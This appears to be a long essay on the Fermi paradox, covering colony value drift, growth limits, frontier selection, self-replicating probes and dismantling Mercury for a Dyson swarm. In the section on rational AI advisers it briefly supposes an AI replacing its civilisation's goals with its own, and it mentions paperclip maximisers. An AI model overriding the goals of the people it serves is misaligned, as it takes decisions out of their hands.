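Small changes in values could add up over many generations of colonies. If each colony founds the next one ten light-years further on, a line of colonies needs 10,000 steps to cross the galaxy. With a 1 per cent chance of a lasting change at each step, practically no line would reach the far side with its original values. Keeping the total risk to 1 per cent would require a risk of about one in a million at each step.

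Engineers can already copy digital files more accurately than that, and Omohundro's chess robot would copy its goal very carefully. It is harder to control how later minds interpret the goal. A colony could inherit the exact instruction "make people happy" and, after a million years of learning, disagree with its founders about what counts as a person.

A mind with linear values, which values each new star as much as the first, might not be deterred much by the risk of a colony becoming disloyal. A colony with an even chance of staying loyal is still worth half a star to it, far more than the resources needed to build a small probe. The risk that a colony attacks is a bigger problem. Suppose each new colony brings a one-in-a-million chance of a war in which the mind loses everything. If the mind has N systems, its expected loss from founding another colony is N/1,000,000 systems, and its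 expected gain is one. It should therefore stop at about a million systems, even with linear values.

The risk of rebellion can deter minds that diminishing returns can't, but only if one rebel colony could take everything. Distance protects a large domain, because an attacker would also need many thousands of years to cross it. If the worst possible war would destroy a thousand systems, the expected loss from founding a colony is never more than a thousandth of a system, so the mind has no reason to stop.

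Staying at home is also risky, because other civilisations could take the stars instead. A colony whose values have drifted at least started with its founders' values, which a civilisation from another world never had. A mind that worries about rivals might therefore expand early. It could try to avoid creating new rivals by sending machines that mine and build but can't choose their own goals, if such simple machines could operate alone for thousands of years.

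Drift could also bring expansion back after a civilisation has given it up. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* quotes the astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio, who wrote in 2024 that posthuman evolution "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all" because natural selection will play no part in it. That could be true of a single unified mind. But once there are many colonies with different values, natural selection will favour expansion again, because the colonies that found more new colonies will have more descendants.

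### Limits to growth

Civilisations might also stop because they can't keep growing. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) that we see no extraterrestrials because exponential or other fast growth is unsustainable for intelligent civilisations. On this view, those that try to expand rapidly don't last, leaving the slower ones. Haqq-Misra and Baum point out that human population growth is slowing, and cite the Kung San of the Kalahari Desert as a society that has managed without rapid growth. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) supports their argument with ecological economics, which compares an economy to a metabolism that must keep taking in matter and energy to maintain itself.

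Exponential growth has to end. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) likens the proposal to Colin McInnes's "light cage", a limit on growth set by the speed of light. If a population grows by 1 per cent a year at constant density, the volume it occupies must grow at the same rate, and the radius at a third of that rate. Once the radius reaches 300 light-years, the edge has to move outwards at the speed of light. Beyond that radius, the population would have to expand faster than light to keep growing by 1 per cent a year.

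However, a civilisation can stop growing exponentially and still keep expanding. Suppose its settlement front, the edge of the region it occupies, moves outward at a tenth of the speed of light. When the front is 1,000 light-years from home, the occupied volume grows by only about 0.03 per cent a year. That is far slower than the growth that worries ecological economists, yet the front would still cross the galaxy in about a million years.

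Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that a slower-growing humanity could still colonise space, and that a fast-growing civilisation might colonise the galaxy before it collapsed. In that case we might expect to find its ruins.

According to the 2011 paper, colonising other stars probably wouldn't lead to collapse, because so little can travel between them. A colony that can't rely on shipments from its neighbours has to support itself, so it needn't fail when they do. The paper adds that sustainability can't resolve the paradox if it restrains only some civilisations before they leave home, because the others would still expand.

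Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett (2022) offered a more specific mechanism, which they call "asymptotic burnout". They start from research on cities, which finds that economic output grows faster than population. With a typical exponent of about 1.15, a city twice as large produces about 2.2 times as much. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a planet-wide civilisation with good enough communications behaves like one enormous city. In the simplest form of such a model, size N grows as

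dN/dt = aN<sup>β</sup>, with β greater than 1

The constant *a* sets the pace of growth. N becomes infinite after 1/((β − 1)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. At 2 per cent a year and β = 1.15, that takes about 330 years. No real civilisation can become infinite, so it must run short of something unless an innovation resets the process. A larger civilisation grows faster, so each reset gives it less time. If it is a thousand times larger when it starts again, it has about 120 years.

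In Wong and Bartlett's account, a civilisation that pursues unlimited growth eventually can't innovate quickly enough and burns out, unless it sees the crisis coming and chooses stability instead. They call this choice "homeostatic awakening". A civilisation that made it would have no wish to spread across the galaxy and would be hard to detect.

The mechanism is plausible for a crowded planet, but it depends on everyone being in close contact. A civilisation spread across stars, where messages take years to arrive, no longer functions as a single city, so the runaway growth need not extend beyond each system. Wong and Bartlett therefore explain why a civilisation might never leave home better than they explain why it would stop after settling ten stars.

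Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam (2024) based their limit on thermodynamics instead. A civilisation turns nearly all the energy it uses into heat, so if its energy use keeps growing, it will eventually overheat its planet. They calculated that energy use growing at about 1 per cent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of that growth, whether the energy came from its star or from fuels on the planet.

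A rough calculation for the Earth gives a similar figure. Humans use about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, and the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, about 6,000 times as much. If human energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, it would equal the absorbed sunlight in roughly 870 years. The planet would then have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now. Since radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the Earth's absolute temperature would increase by about 19 per cent, raising the average surface temperature from 15°C to nearly 70°C, even without any change in the atmosphere.

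The second law of thermodynamics makes waste heat unavoidable, but a civilisation can move its power stations and factories into space, where their heat doesn't warm the planet. Machines that don't need liquid water could also tolerate a hotter planet. Balbi and Lingam's limit therefore gives a civilisation that can build in space a reason to expand beyond its planet. The limit ends expansion only for civilisations that make their planet uninhabitable first, so it is a possible late filter rather than evidence that advanced civilisations want few resources.

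### Would rational advisers call off the expansion?

In May 2026 the astrophysicist Sergey Popov suggested in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant* that artificial intelligence might change what a civilisation decides to do. Ivliev (2026) summarises his argument in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. As civilisations become too complex for their members to steer, they hand more large decisions to AI. If the main motives for settling the galaxy are irrational ones, such as prestige and romance, then involving rational AI in the decision could make the project unattractive.

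The Moon landings lend Popov's proposal some support. The United States sent astronauts there largely to beat the Soviet Union, and made its last landing less than four years after its first. A sober adviser might well have opposed the whole programme. But Ivliev replies that rationality depends on goals. If a civilisation wants glory, a good adviser could help it find the most efficient way to get it. Popov's proposal works only if people lose interest once they see what their goals would require, or if the AI replaces those goals with its own. It also doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser or the total utilitarian, since neither wants the stars for prestige.

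Ivliev's main answer is that insurance against catastrophe would survive rational scrutiny. A civilisation confined to one star system could lose everything to a war, an engineered pandemic or an AI failure. Ivliev writes the condition for sending backups elsewhere as

pV > c

where p is the probability of such a catastrophe, V is the value the civilisation places on its survival and on preserving its knowledge and biological heritage, and c is the cost of the programme as a share of its energy budget.

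Ivliev estimates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules. Sending one a year for 10,000 years would reach about 10,000 nearby systems. A civilisation using 10<sup>16</sup> watts, roughly a planet's supply, generates enough energy in 45 seconds to accelerate all of them. If it values its survival as highly as everything else it does with its energy, the programme is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe over those 10,000 years is above about one in 7 billion. This excludes the energy needed to build the probes, slow them down and replace failures. But if the whole programme took a million times more energy, a chance of one in 7,000 would be enough to justify it.

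The formula assumes that the backups work and that the civilisation regards a distant copy of its knowledge as a form of survival. A mind that cares only about its own continued experience might not see it that way. Still, many civilisations would probably meet the condition, and Popov's proposal gives them no reason to refuse.

The need for backups doesn't give a mind a reason to expand without limit, however. If each of ten independent sites has a one-in-ten chance of being destroyed in some period, the chance of losing all ten is one in 10 billion, so an eleventh site adds almost no protection. A backup also doesn't need to consume the star it orbits, and Ivliev expects this kind of expansion to be small and quiet. Universe Today, reporting on his paper, adds the worry that keeping everything in one galaxy is also risky, but a mind could deal with that by sending a few archives to other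 galaxies.

These odds hold only if disasters strike each site independently. A hostile expander would take one site after another, so ten small archives would be no better protected than one. A mind that fears such a rival has a reason to keep claiming stars before the rival does.

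## Would a single expander be enough to fill the galaxy?

One civilisation that kept expanding could fill the galaxy even if all the others stayed home. According to *Interstellar Probes* (2026), an article on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, if a single civilisation had sent out self-replicating probes, the probes should have reached every star by now. A reason to stop expanding, such as diminishing returns or fear of rebellious colonies, can therefore explain the silence only if it holds for every civilisation that could have reached us.

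Suppose that N civilisations have arisen, and that each refrains from expanding with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that they all refrain is p<sup>N</sup>. If p = 0.99 and N = 1,000, that is about 4 in 100,000. For an even chance that all 1,000 refrain, p would have to be about 0.9993.

Factions make universal restraint harder, because a company or a religious sect might launch a probe after the rest of its civilisation had decided against it. If each of the 1,000 civilisations contains 1,000 groups able to do so, a million groups choose independently. For an even chance that none of them launches a probe, each must refrain with a probability of about 99.99993 per cent.

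The argument is weak if civilisations are rare. With only ten of them and no factions, p = 0.99 gives a 90 per cent chance of silence.

Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, rejects all sociological explanations because they must apply to every civilisation, an objection he traces to Hart. He adds that probes would keep spreading after the civilisation that sent them had died out. A short lifespan therefore helps to explain the silence only if civilisations die out before they launch their first probe.

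### Selection at the frontier

Restraint can also break down after settlement has begun. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled a wave of colonisation in which a "seed" (a ship or probe) lands at an "oasis" such as a star, grows a colony and launches more seeds. He assumed that colonists' values vary or can change, and that colonies are free to act on those values. He also assumed nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first.

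Suppose most colonies spend 1,000 years building cities and monuments before they launch seeds at a tenth of the speed of light to stars ten light-years away. A few skip the monuments and launch after 900 years, so each of their hops takes 1,000 years instead of 1,100. After a hundred hops, these faster colonists are 10,000 years ahead and have first choice of every star. The colonists at the front therefore descend from those who didn't build monuments, even though the founders may have loved them.

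Hanson made this precise by calculating how many surviving seeds a colony can expect to deliver to the next set of oases:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C × A)

Here x is the distance each seed flies, v is its speed and T is the time from one landing to the next, so T − x/v is how long a colony grows before launching. R is the resources it has left by then after building a launch site. C is the resources needed for one more seed, and A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the trip.

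The lineage advances at an average speed of x/T. If G is 2, its colonies could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still replace themselves. Any that did so would pull ahead of the rest. This favors earlier launches until G falls to 1, when going any faster would make the lineage die out. At a stable front, therefore, only one seed per colony survives, on average, to found another colony.

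Colonists at the front would also accept far fewer seeds if those seeds were tougher. If seeds face a constant risk per light-year and only one in a trillion survives, halving that risk raises the survival rate to one in a million. A colony would therefore do as well with a million of the tougher seeds as with a trillion ordinary ones.

The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) describes a hypothetical race between "Eudaimonians", who want to fill star systems with happy people, and "Locusts", who want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians needn't lose by much, because they could behave like Locusts at the front, store their values, and create the happy people later in the territory behind it. Selection would then determine the pioneers' behavior but not their ultimate goals.

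Hanson's colonists, however, don't settle down when they fall behind. They keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry to catch up, so they have no time for slow projects, which may include collecting most of a star's light. Hanson compares the wave of colonization to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Such a wave could have passed the Solar System long ago and left it in a large, quiet region full of unused resources.

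The selection argument therefore supports premise 1 less than it first appears to. Selection at the front favours speed, and fast colonists may leave most of a star system unused. Hanson acknowledges that slower waves could follow and use what the first had left. A second wave from the same source would fill less than half the volume of the first if it travelled at less than 79 per cent of its speed, but this difference matters only while both are still spreading. Even a wave moving at a hundredth of the speed of light would cross the Milky Way in about 10 million years, so the slow waves should have arrived by now too. The quiet region could have stayed quiet only if the colonists in every later wave also judged its resources not worth taking.

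Hanson's model is testable in other ways. It predicts a visible "wall" of colonisation at some distance, a shortage of resources that support rapid growth, and perhaps abandoned mines and launchers.

### Does selection apply to machines?

Rees and Livio's 2024 claim that posthuman minds need not be expansionist rests on the premise that natural selection will no longer shape them. But selection can also act on machines, provided that they copy themselves, the copies inherit variations, and some variants make more copies than others. Self-replicating probes would meet the first condition by definition, so the dispute is about the other two.

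The number of generations also matters. Suppose one probe in a million has a variation that lets it make 1 per cent more copies per generation. Its descendants will be in the majority after about 1,400 generations, but after 24 their share will have grown by only about a quarter.

Ellery chose 24 generations because that many would produce 424 billion probes if every probe makes two copies and carries on working. He argues that storing several copies of the program and using error-correcting codes could prevent evolution over so few generations. The Golay code, for example, adds 11 check digits to every 12 binary digits of data and can repair any three errors in the resulting block of 23.

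But 24 generations would produce enough probes without spreading them across the galaxy. Ellery assumes trips of about 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, or ten light-years each. After 24 trips, a lineage would be at most 240 light-years from home, and crossing the galaxy would take 10,000. Probes could instead travel much further on each trip. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that long-range colonisation involves few generations, and that competition might therefore produce different strategies from those in Hanson's model.

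Perfect copying preserves any differences that exist at the start. If 999 civilisations perfectly copy minds that stay at home, and one perfectly copies minds that expand, the expanders will fill the galaxy without any mutation. Rees and Livio may be right about the typical machine mind, but whether the galaxy stays silent depends on the exceptions.

### Sagan and Newman against Tipler

Sagan and Newman, who had already argued that settlement would spread slowly, answered Tipler in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), they assumed that self-replicating probes would multiply much faster than Tipler had supposed, and concluded that the probes should already have begun consuming a huge fraction of the galaxy's raw materials. Tipler took the absence of probes as evidence that nobody existed to build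 them, but Sagan and Newman saw it as a sign that intelligent beings had chosen not to build them, because the machines would endanger their makers and everyone else. They argued that a prudent civilisation would also try to destroy any it found.

Ellery describes Freitas's design for a probe carrying a 450-tonne factory. The Milky Way's stars have a mass of roughly 2 × 10<sup>41</sup> kilograms, so after 119 unchecked doublings the factories would outweigh all the stars. If the machines could use only elements heavier than helium, which make up about 2 per cent of that mass, they would run out of material about six doublings sooner. At one doubling every 500 years, 119 doublings would take about 60,000 years, less time than light needs to cross the galaxy. The machines' speed of travel would therefore limit them more than their rate of copying.

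Tipler's argument needs only one imprudent civilisation, so the prudence of the others doesn't refute it. Humans built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons while knowing that using them could destroy the countries that owned them. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Sagan and Newman acknowledged that their own position requires mutual respect to extend "with very high precision, to every state and every individual within the civilization". They expected this because they thought aggressive civilisations destroy themselves once they have sufficiently terrible weapons.

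That could remove conquerors, but not a peaceful civilisation that wanted only lifeless stars. An aggressive civilisation might also launch its probes before its final war.

Ellery recalls in *The prospect of von Neumann probes* that he was a "staunch Saganite" as a student, but he now defends Tipler's conclusion. He thinks the probes are too useful for everyone to reject, because they could scout ahead of migrants, secure an early advantage or provide insurance against disaster at home. He also thinks engineers could make them safe by preventing them from learning new behaviour and limiting how many times they can copy themselves.

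These safeguards address the fear that the probes would run out of control, but they also make the probes harder to notice. A machine that stops after making a few copies might leave only a small probe at each star, and Ellery concedes that nobody has mapped the Solar System well enough to rule out undetected probes. So the safer the machines are, the less we can infer from untouched planets about whether anyone built them.

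### When the choices are not independent

The p<sup>N</sup> calculation assumes that each choice is independent. If one authority or one cause can determine all of them, N no longer matters.

Bostrom's singleton could ban expansion and stop every faction in its domain from leaving. Hanson argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that our descendants' behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. For a ban on expansion to work, that coordination has to come before the first launch, because nobody could catch a ship already travelling at the highest attainable speed.

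If each of the 1,000 civilisations became a singleton, there would be 1,000 choices instead of a million. With p = 0.99, the chance of silence would still be only 4 in 100,000. To raise it further, one authority would have to control the other civilisations as well, which means sending something to their stars.

The older civilisations could police the younger ones. They would have a motive, because the forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists self-replicating machines among the threats that could destroy a galaxy-wide civilisation. If one civilisation can enforce restraint, the others don't all have to choose it. Suppose that each of the 1,000 civilisations has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a greedy expander and a 1 per cent chance of becoming a police force, and that the first of either kind takes control of the galaxy. The police would then take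 control about half the time. If would-be police were a tenth as common as greedy expanders, they would still take control about one time in eleven.

The police would need to be almost everywhere. If their nearest base were ten light-years away, news of an illegal replicator would take ten years to arrive, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take another hundred to get there. In those 110 years, a replicator that doubled every ten years would have become about 2,000 machines. A permanent guard in each system would work better, but that would amount to a galaxy-wide expansion by a mind that wants very little from each star. We would also have to explain why we haven't noticed the guards.

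Machines that merely preyed on other machines probably wouldn't stop them from spreading. Ellery reports that in a 2019 model by Duncan Forgan, the populations of predator and prey probes oscillated and then stabilized, with large numbers of prey still spreading. Machines meant to police the galaxy would have to keep hunting even when their targets were scarce.

A shared cause could produce silence even if no civilisation polices the others. Interstellar travel might be impossible for everyone, or building advanced AI might lead every civilisation to the same outcome. Someone who gives such a cause a 10 per cent chance should give silence at least a 10 per cent chance, however many civilisations there are. If they are also certain that 1,000 civilisations arose, and that each would have a 0.99 probability of not expanding without a shared cause, the silence should make them almost certain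 that the shared cause exists. The silence would be much weaker evidence of a shared cause for someone who thinks that perhaps no other civilisation arose.

### Ćirković's city-states

In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) argues that advanced civilisations would normally stay compact. He contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads through the galaxy and keeps adding to its population, with a "city-state", which uses the resources of its own planetary system and perhaps a few neighbours. The city-state tries to use matter and energy more efficiently, particularly for computing. Spreading out would make it less efficient by delaying communication.

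Ćirković's main argument concerns motives. Humans fill new territory and have children because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. He points out that many futurists explain human behaviour this way, yet expect minds that have left biology behind to keep pursuing the same aims with better tools. He thinks such minds would find digital worlds more attractive because they could reshape them at will.

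A city-state need not leave even when its star dies. Fusion converts less than 1 per cent of a star's mass into energy, and Ćirković says the remnant's gravitational field holds at least ten times as much usable energy. He adds that wars of expansion waste resources, that settlers would damage alien biospheres, and that a government could turn its colonial forces against its own citizens. He also appeals to history, in which city-states have been far more common than empires, though he admits this is his weakest evidence.

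These are good reasons not to treat expansion as the default. Ćirković's city-state would also still monitor the galaxy with telescopes and tiny probes. But his case for its dominance has two gaps. First, losing biological motives doesn't remove the instrumental reasons for acquiring resources, which apply even to a machine that never had ancestors. Second, he assumes that Hanson's burning of the cosmic commons is so obviously bad that civilisations would foresee it and avoid it. In Hanson's model, foresight doesn't help, because a colony that holds back loses the next star to one that doesn't. The colonies would need some way to enforce restraint. Ćirković mentions one, an idea he credits to Parkinson, in which efficient city-states contain any neighbour that tries to build an empire.

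Without containment, his argument works best if there are few civilisations. If ten have arisen in the Milky Way and each has a 95 per cent chance of becoming a city-state, there is a 60 per cent chance that none became an empire. But if expanders can travel between galaxies, the count has to include civilisations in other galaxies too. Ellery cites work by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that extends the Fermi paradox to 2.5 million galaxies, assuming travel at half the speed of light over the last 2 billion years. With ten civilisations in each galaxy, there would be an even chance that none became an empire only if fewer than about three in 100 million civilisations do so.

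## How fast could a star system be taken apart and used?

The Sun produces 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, about 19 trillion times the 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts that humans use. If human energy use kept growing by 2 per cent a year, it would equal the Sun's whole output in roughly 1,500 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, write the time it takes to reach a limit as

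t = k/r

where r is the yearly growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by present use. For the Sun's output, k is 30.6, so growth of 2 per cent gives 1,530 years. Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, reached almost the same figure. They also calculated that demand would equal the output of the whole Milky Way about 1,200 years later.

Nobody could meet that demand, because even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. By the reasoning behind McInnes's light cage, a civilisation growing by 2 per cent a year would have to spread at the speed of light once its territory had a radius of 150 light-years. By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, that would happen about 2,075 years from now, when the civilisation was using as much energy as some 50,000 Suns produce. After that, the volume of its territory could grow no faster than the cube of time. Once the territory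 was wider than the thickness of the galaxy's disc, a few thousand light-years, growth would slow to the square of time.

The 2 per cent growth rate is an extrapolation. In *Kardashev's Conundrum*, Gurovich (2026) fitted curves to world energy figures from 1965 to 2024. Exponential growth of 2.01 per cent a year fits them well, but so does a straight line that adds about 2.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> watts every year. The line would not reach the Sun's output for 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. Gurovich concludes that civilisations are unlikely ever to use a whole star's energy. Sixty years of data from one planet is limited evidence for that conclusion, especially since nobody has yet built a factory in space.

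If growth is exponential, its rate hardly matters for the Fermi paradox. At 0.1 per cent a year, demand would equal the Sun's output in about 31,000 years. Nachtrieb and Smith also consider 15 per cent, the recent growth rate of electricity demand from AI, at which demand would reach that level in about 200 years. But data centres now use only a small share of the world's energy, and their growth would have to continue at that pace for two centuries.

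These calculations show how quickly demand could grow, but not whether anyone could build the collectors in time.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, ask how quickly machines could build a Dyson swarm without human labour. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything nature does, including self-replication and intelligence, and to automate any task a person can perform. The size of a project would then matter much less, because machines could build more machines to do the work.

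Their swarm is made from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in iron. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> square metres. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over that area, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the weight of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. The work proceeds in a loop:

1. Machines cover one square kilometre of Mercury with solar panels, which turn a third of the sunlight into usable power.
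2. A tenth of that power launches material into space. The rest goes into processing rock, or is lost.
3. Half of the material is suitable for collectors. Turning it into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
4. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, where the machines use it to launch more material.

Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9,200 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors provides about 300 megawatts for launching. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, so the launchers can lift about 34 kilograms a second, or a million tonnes a year, enough for 136 square kilometres of new collectors. Because each square kilometre can supply material for so many more, growth is limited mainly by the five-year wait before each batch starts working.

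Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the machines would dismantle Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. Growing from one square kilometre of collectors to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings. If the last collectors start work five years after the last rock leaves Mercury, the collecting area has to double about every eight months.

Even if processing took 50 years instead of five, the same loop would dismantle Mercury in two or three centuries.

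### The energy needed

The energy requirement is easy to check without their model. Pulling a planet of uniform density apart against its own gravity takes

U = 3GM<sup>2</sup>/(5R)

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the planet's mass and R is its radius. The table compares this energy with the Sun's total output.

| Body | Energy to pull it apart | Time the Sun takes to produce it |
|---|---|---|
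| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> joules | 0.2 seconds |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules | 1.3 hours |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules | about a week |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10<sup>36</sup> joules | about 170 years |

Real planets are denser towards the centre, which raises these figures somewhat. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) recounts Dyson's estimate that taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would require 800 years of sunlight. The paper also points out that the builders need a star's worth of power before they have the collectors to supply it, and predicts that construction would take much longer than 1,000 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's loop addresses this bootstrap problem by starting with a small planet and a single square kilometre of collectors.

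A full swarm that turned a third of the Sun's light into power could recover the 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules used to dismantle Mercury in four hours. If only a tenth of that power went into lifting material, it would still produce that much energy for lifting in under two days. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy Is Not Worth It* reports a much longer recovery time of 174 years, calculated by the Forbes writer Alex Knapp with help from the astronomer Phil Plait. That estimate implies an average power of about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> watts, less than a millionth of the Sun's output.

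### Melting the machinery

Heat is a much more serious problem. Near the end of Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, the collectors send Mercury more than 10<sup>24</sup> watts. Much of that becomes heat, which a planet can lose only by radiating it from its surface. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if all the Sun's power reached Mercury as heat, the surface would have to be at about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, but the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 kelvin.

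Mirrors alone could not heat Mercury beyond the temperature of the Sun's surface. Sandberg has explained that the plan is instead to turn sunlight into electricity and send it as something like a microwave beam. That avoids the limit on concentrating sunlight, but the receivers and launchers on Mercury would still melt.

So the builders would have to limit the power, which sets a minimum time for the job. If every joule spent lifting material leaves another joule of heat on the planet, as the post assumes, the minimum times are roughly as follows.

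| Highest surface temperature allowed | Time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|
| 4,000 K (the best materials melt) | 50 years |
| 3,000 K (iron and rock boil) | 170 years |
| 2,000 K (iron and rock melt) | 850 years |
| 1,000 K | 14,000 years |

Even these times are optimistic. They would be about nine times longer if only a tenth of the power went into lifting, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, and the rest became heat. At 1,000 kelvin, the work would then take more than 120,000 years.

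The post considers some elaborate remedies, such as launching from tungsten barges floating on lava. Mining smaller bodies is more promising because the energy needed to pull a body apart grows with the fifth power of its radius, while the surface that radiates heat grows only with the square. At 1,000 kelvin, and under the post's assumption about heat, dismantling Ceres would take about 15 years. Sunlight there is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury, but lifting a kilogram off Ceres takes about 70 times less energy.

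Ceres might even provide enough material. Armstrong and Sandberg think most of each collector would be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over a more rigid frame. An iron film of that thickness covering a whole sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance would have about a third of the mass of Ceres. Sandberg now prefers even lighter foil collectors, which would not need to orbit because the pressure of sunlight could hold them up. He thinks the builders could use only the biggest asteroids and leave Mercury intact.

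The heat objection therefore rules out the 31-year schedule for Mercury, but it weakens premise 3 much less, because even 120,000 years is only about a hundred-thousandth of the galaxy's age.

### Machines that build machines

All these schedules depend on factories that can copy themselves, and nobody has built one that can do this from raw rock without help. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) describes a fully robotic, independent version as beyond current technology. It instead proposes factories supervised by astronauts on Mercury, Mars or the asteroids, and factories on the Moon controlled remotely from Earth. These would not copy themselves exactly, and might at first need some of their more expensive equipment from Earth. The paper suggests that an independent factory might come only in the very distant future, from a civilisation that already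 has a Dyson swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs the independent factory first, to build the swarm.

At this scale, the factories would have to make practically everything themselves, including their computer chips and the machines that make the chips. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors have a total mass of about 1.65 × 10<sup>23</sup> kilograms, so importing even a billionth of that from Earth would mean shipping 165 billion tonnes.

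Freitas based his 1980 probe on the British Interplanetary Society's Daedalus starship study and a NASA design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon. The probe would run on nuclear fusion and need only basic artificial intelligence. Armstrong and Sandberg attribute its 500-year copying time largely to how slowly it would gather fuel.

At that rate, 55 doublings would take 27,500 years instead of a few decades. The comparison is unfair to Freitas, since a solar-powered factory beside the Sun would not need to collect fusion fuel. But the argument would still hold with a doubling time hundreds of times longer than Armstrong and Sandberg's, as long as the factory can copy itself. Otherwise, the builders would have to make every collector with a fixed number of machines.

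### What to do with a star

The obvious use for so much power is computing. By Bostrom's figures, one star could run 10<sup>25</sup> human-like minds at once. At the same efficiency, the energy humans use today could run about 500 billion. A civilisation would therefore run short of energy only if it had an enormous digital population or ran far more demanding computations. It might also save energy by waiting to compute until the universe is colder.

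Storing minds would take very little matter. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a diamond in which two kinds of carbon atom serve as ones and zeros. One gram would hold 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> bits. If a brain takes 100 terabytes to record, storing everyone now alive would take about 130 grams of diamond. Most of a dismantled planet would go into solar collectors, radiators and the computers that run the minds.

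Biological people could also use the energy and live in habitats built from the material. The 2021 factory paper suggests that a swarm could support 10<sup>16</sup> people at a very high standard of living. The Sun's output would give each of them up to 38 gigawatts, about 15 million times what the average person uses now.

### Six hours of sunlight

A civilisation could also use the energy to leave its star system. In Armstrong and Sandberg's "Eternity in Six Hours", the six hours are the time a Dyson swarm would need to power launches towards every galaxy within reach.

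Armstrong and Sandberg get such a short time partly by assuming a tiny payload. They take the mass of Freitas's factory, which they put at 500 tonnes, as an upper limit and look to nature for smaller replicators. Some bacteria weigh less than a trillionth of a gram and can copy themselves. A one-gram acorn contains the instructions and machinery to grow an oak, which makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on 30 grams, including an artificial intelligence and manipulator arms. An acorn starts out in soil, with air and water around it, but the replicator would have to start on a bare asteroid. They suggest giving it legs like a centipede's and something like roots to extract minerals.

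Coilguns, which are long rows of electromagnets, or some other fixed launcher would accelerate the probes, so that they didn't have to carry fuel for the launch. They would still need rockets to stop. The change in speed that a rocket can achieve is

Δv = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>1</sub>)]

where c is the speed of light, u is the effective exhaust speed, m<sub>0</sub> is the mass before braking and m<sub>1</sub> is the mass left at the end. Armstrong and Sandberg work through three kinds of rocket.

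| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Probe mass at launch | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kilograms |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes for each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Launch time, 30-gram replicator | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Launch time, 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

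The launch times are based on a swarm that turns a third of the Sun's light into power and a launcher that wastes half of that power. The antimatter figures are also based on the extremely optimistic assumption that making antimatter takes no more energy than the antimatter contains.

Braking is the weakest part of the design. The fission probe needs a million times the replicator's mass to stop it. If its exhaust were half as fast, that ratio would be squared, and stopping 30 grams would take a rocket of about 30 million tonnes. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Sandberg said that critics should concentrate on rocket efficiency and payload size. He thinks it makes no practical difference whether the launches take six hours or 15 years. But with the 500-tonne replicator, a fusion reactor 45 per cent less efficient than the paper assumes would stretch the launches to a billion years.

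Probes might avoid the problem by braking with a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose field pushes against the thin gas between the stars. Sandberg cites a calculation by Dana Andrews and Robert Zubrin in which such a sail slows a probe from 99 per cent of light speed to an ordinary interplanetary speed in about two centuries.

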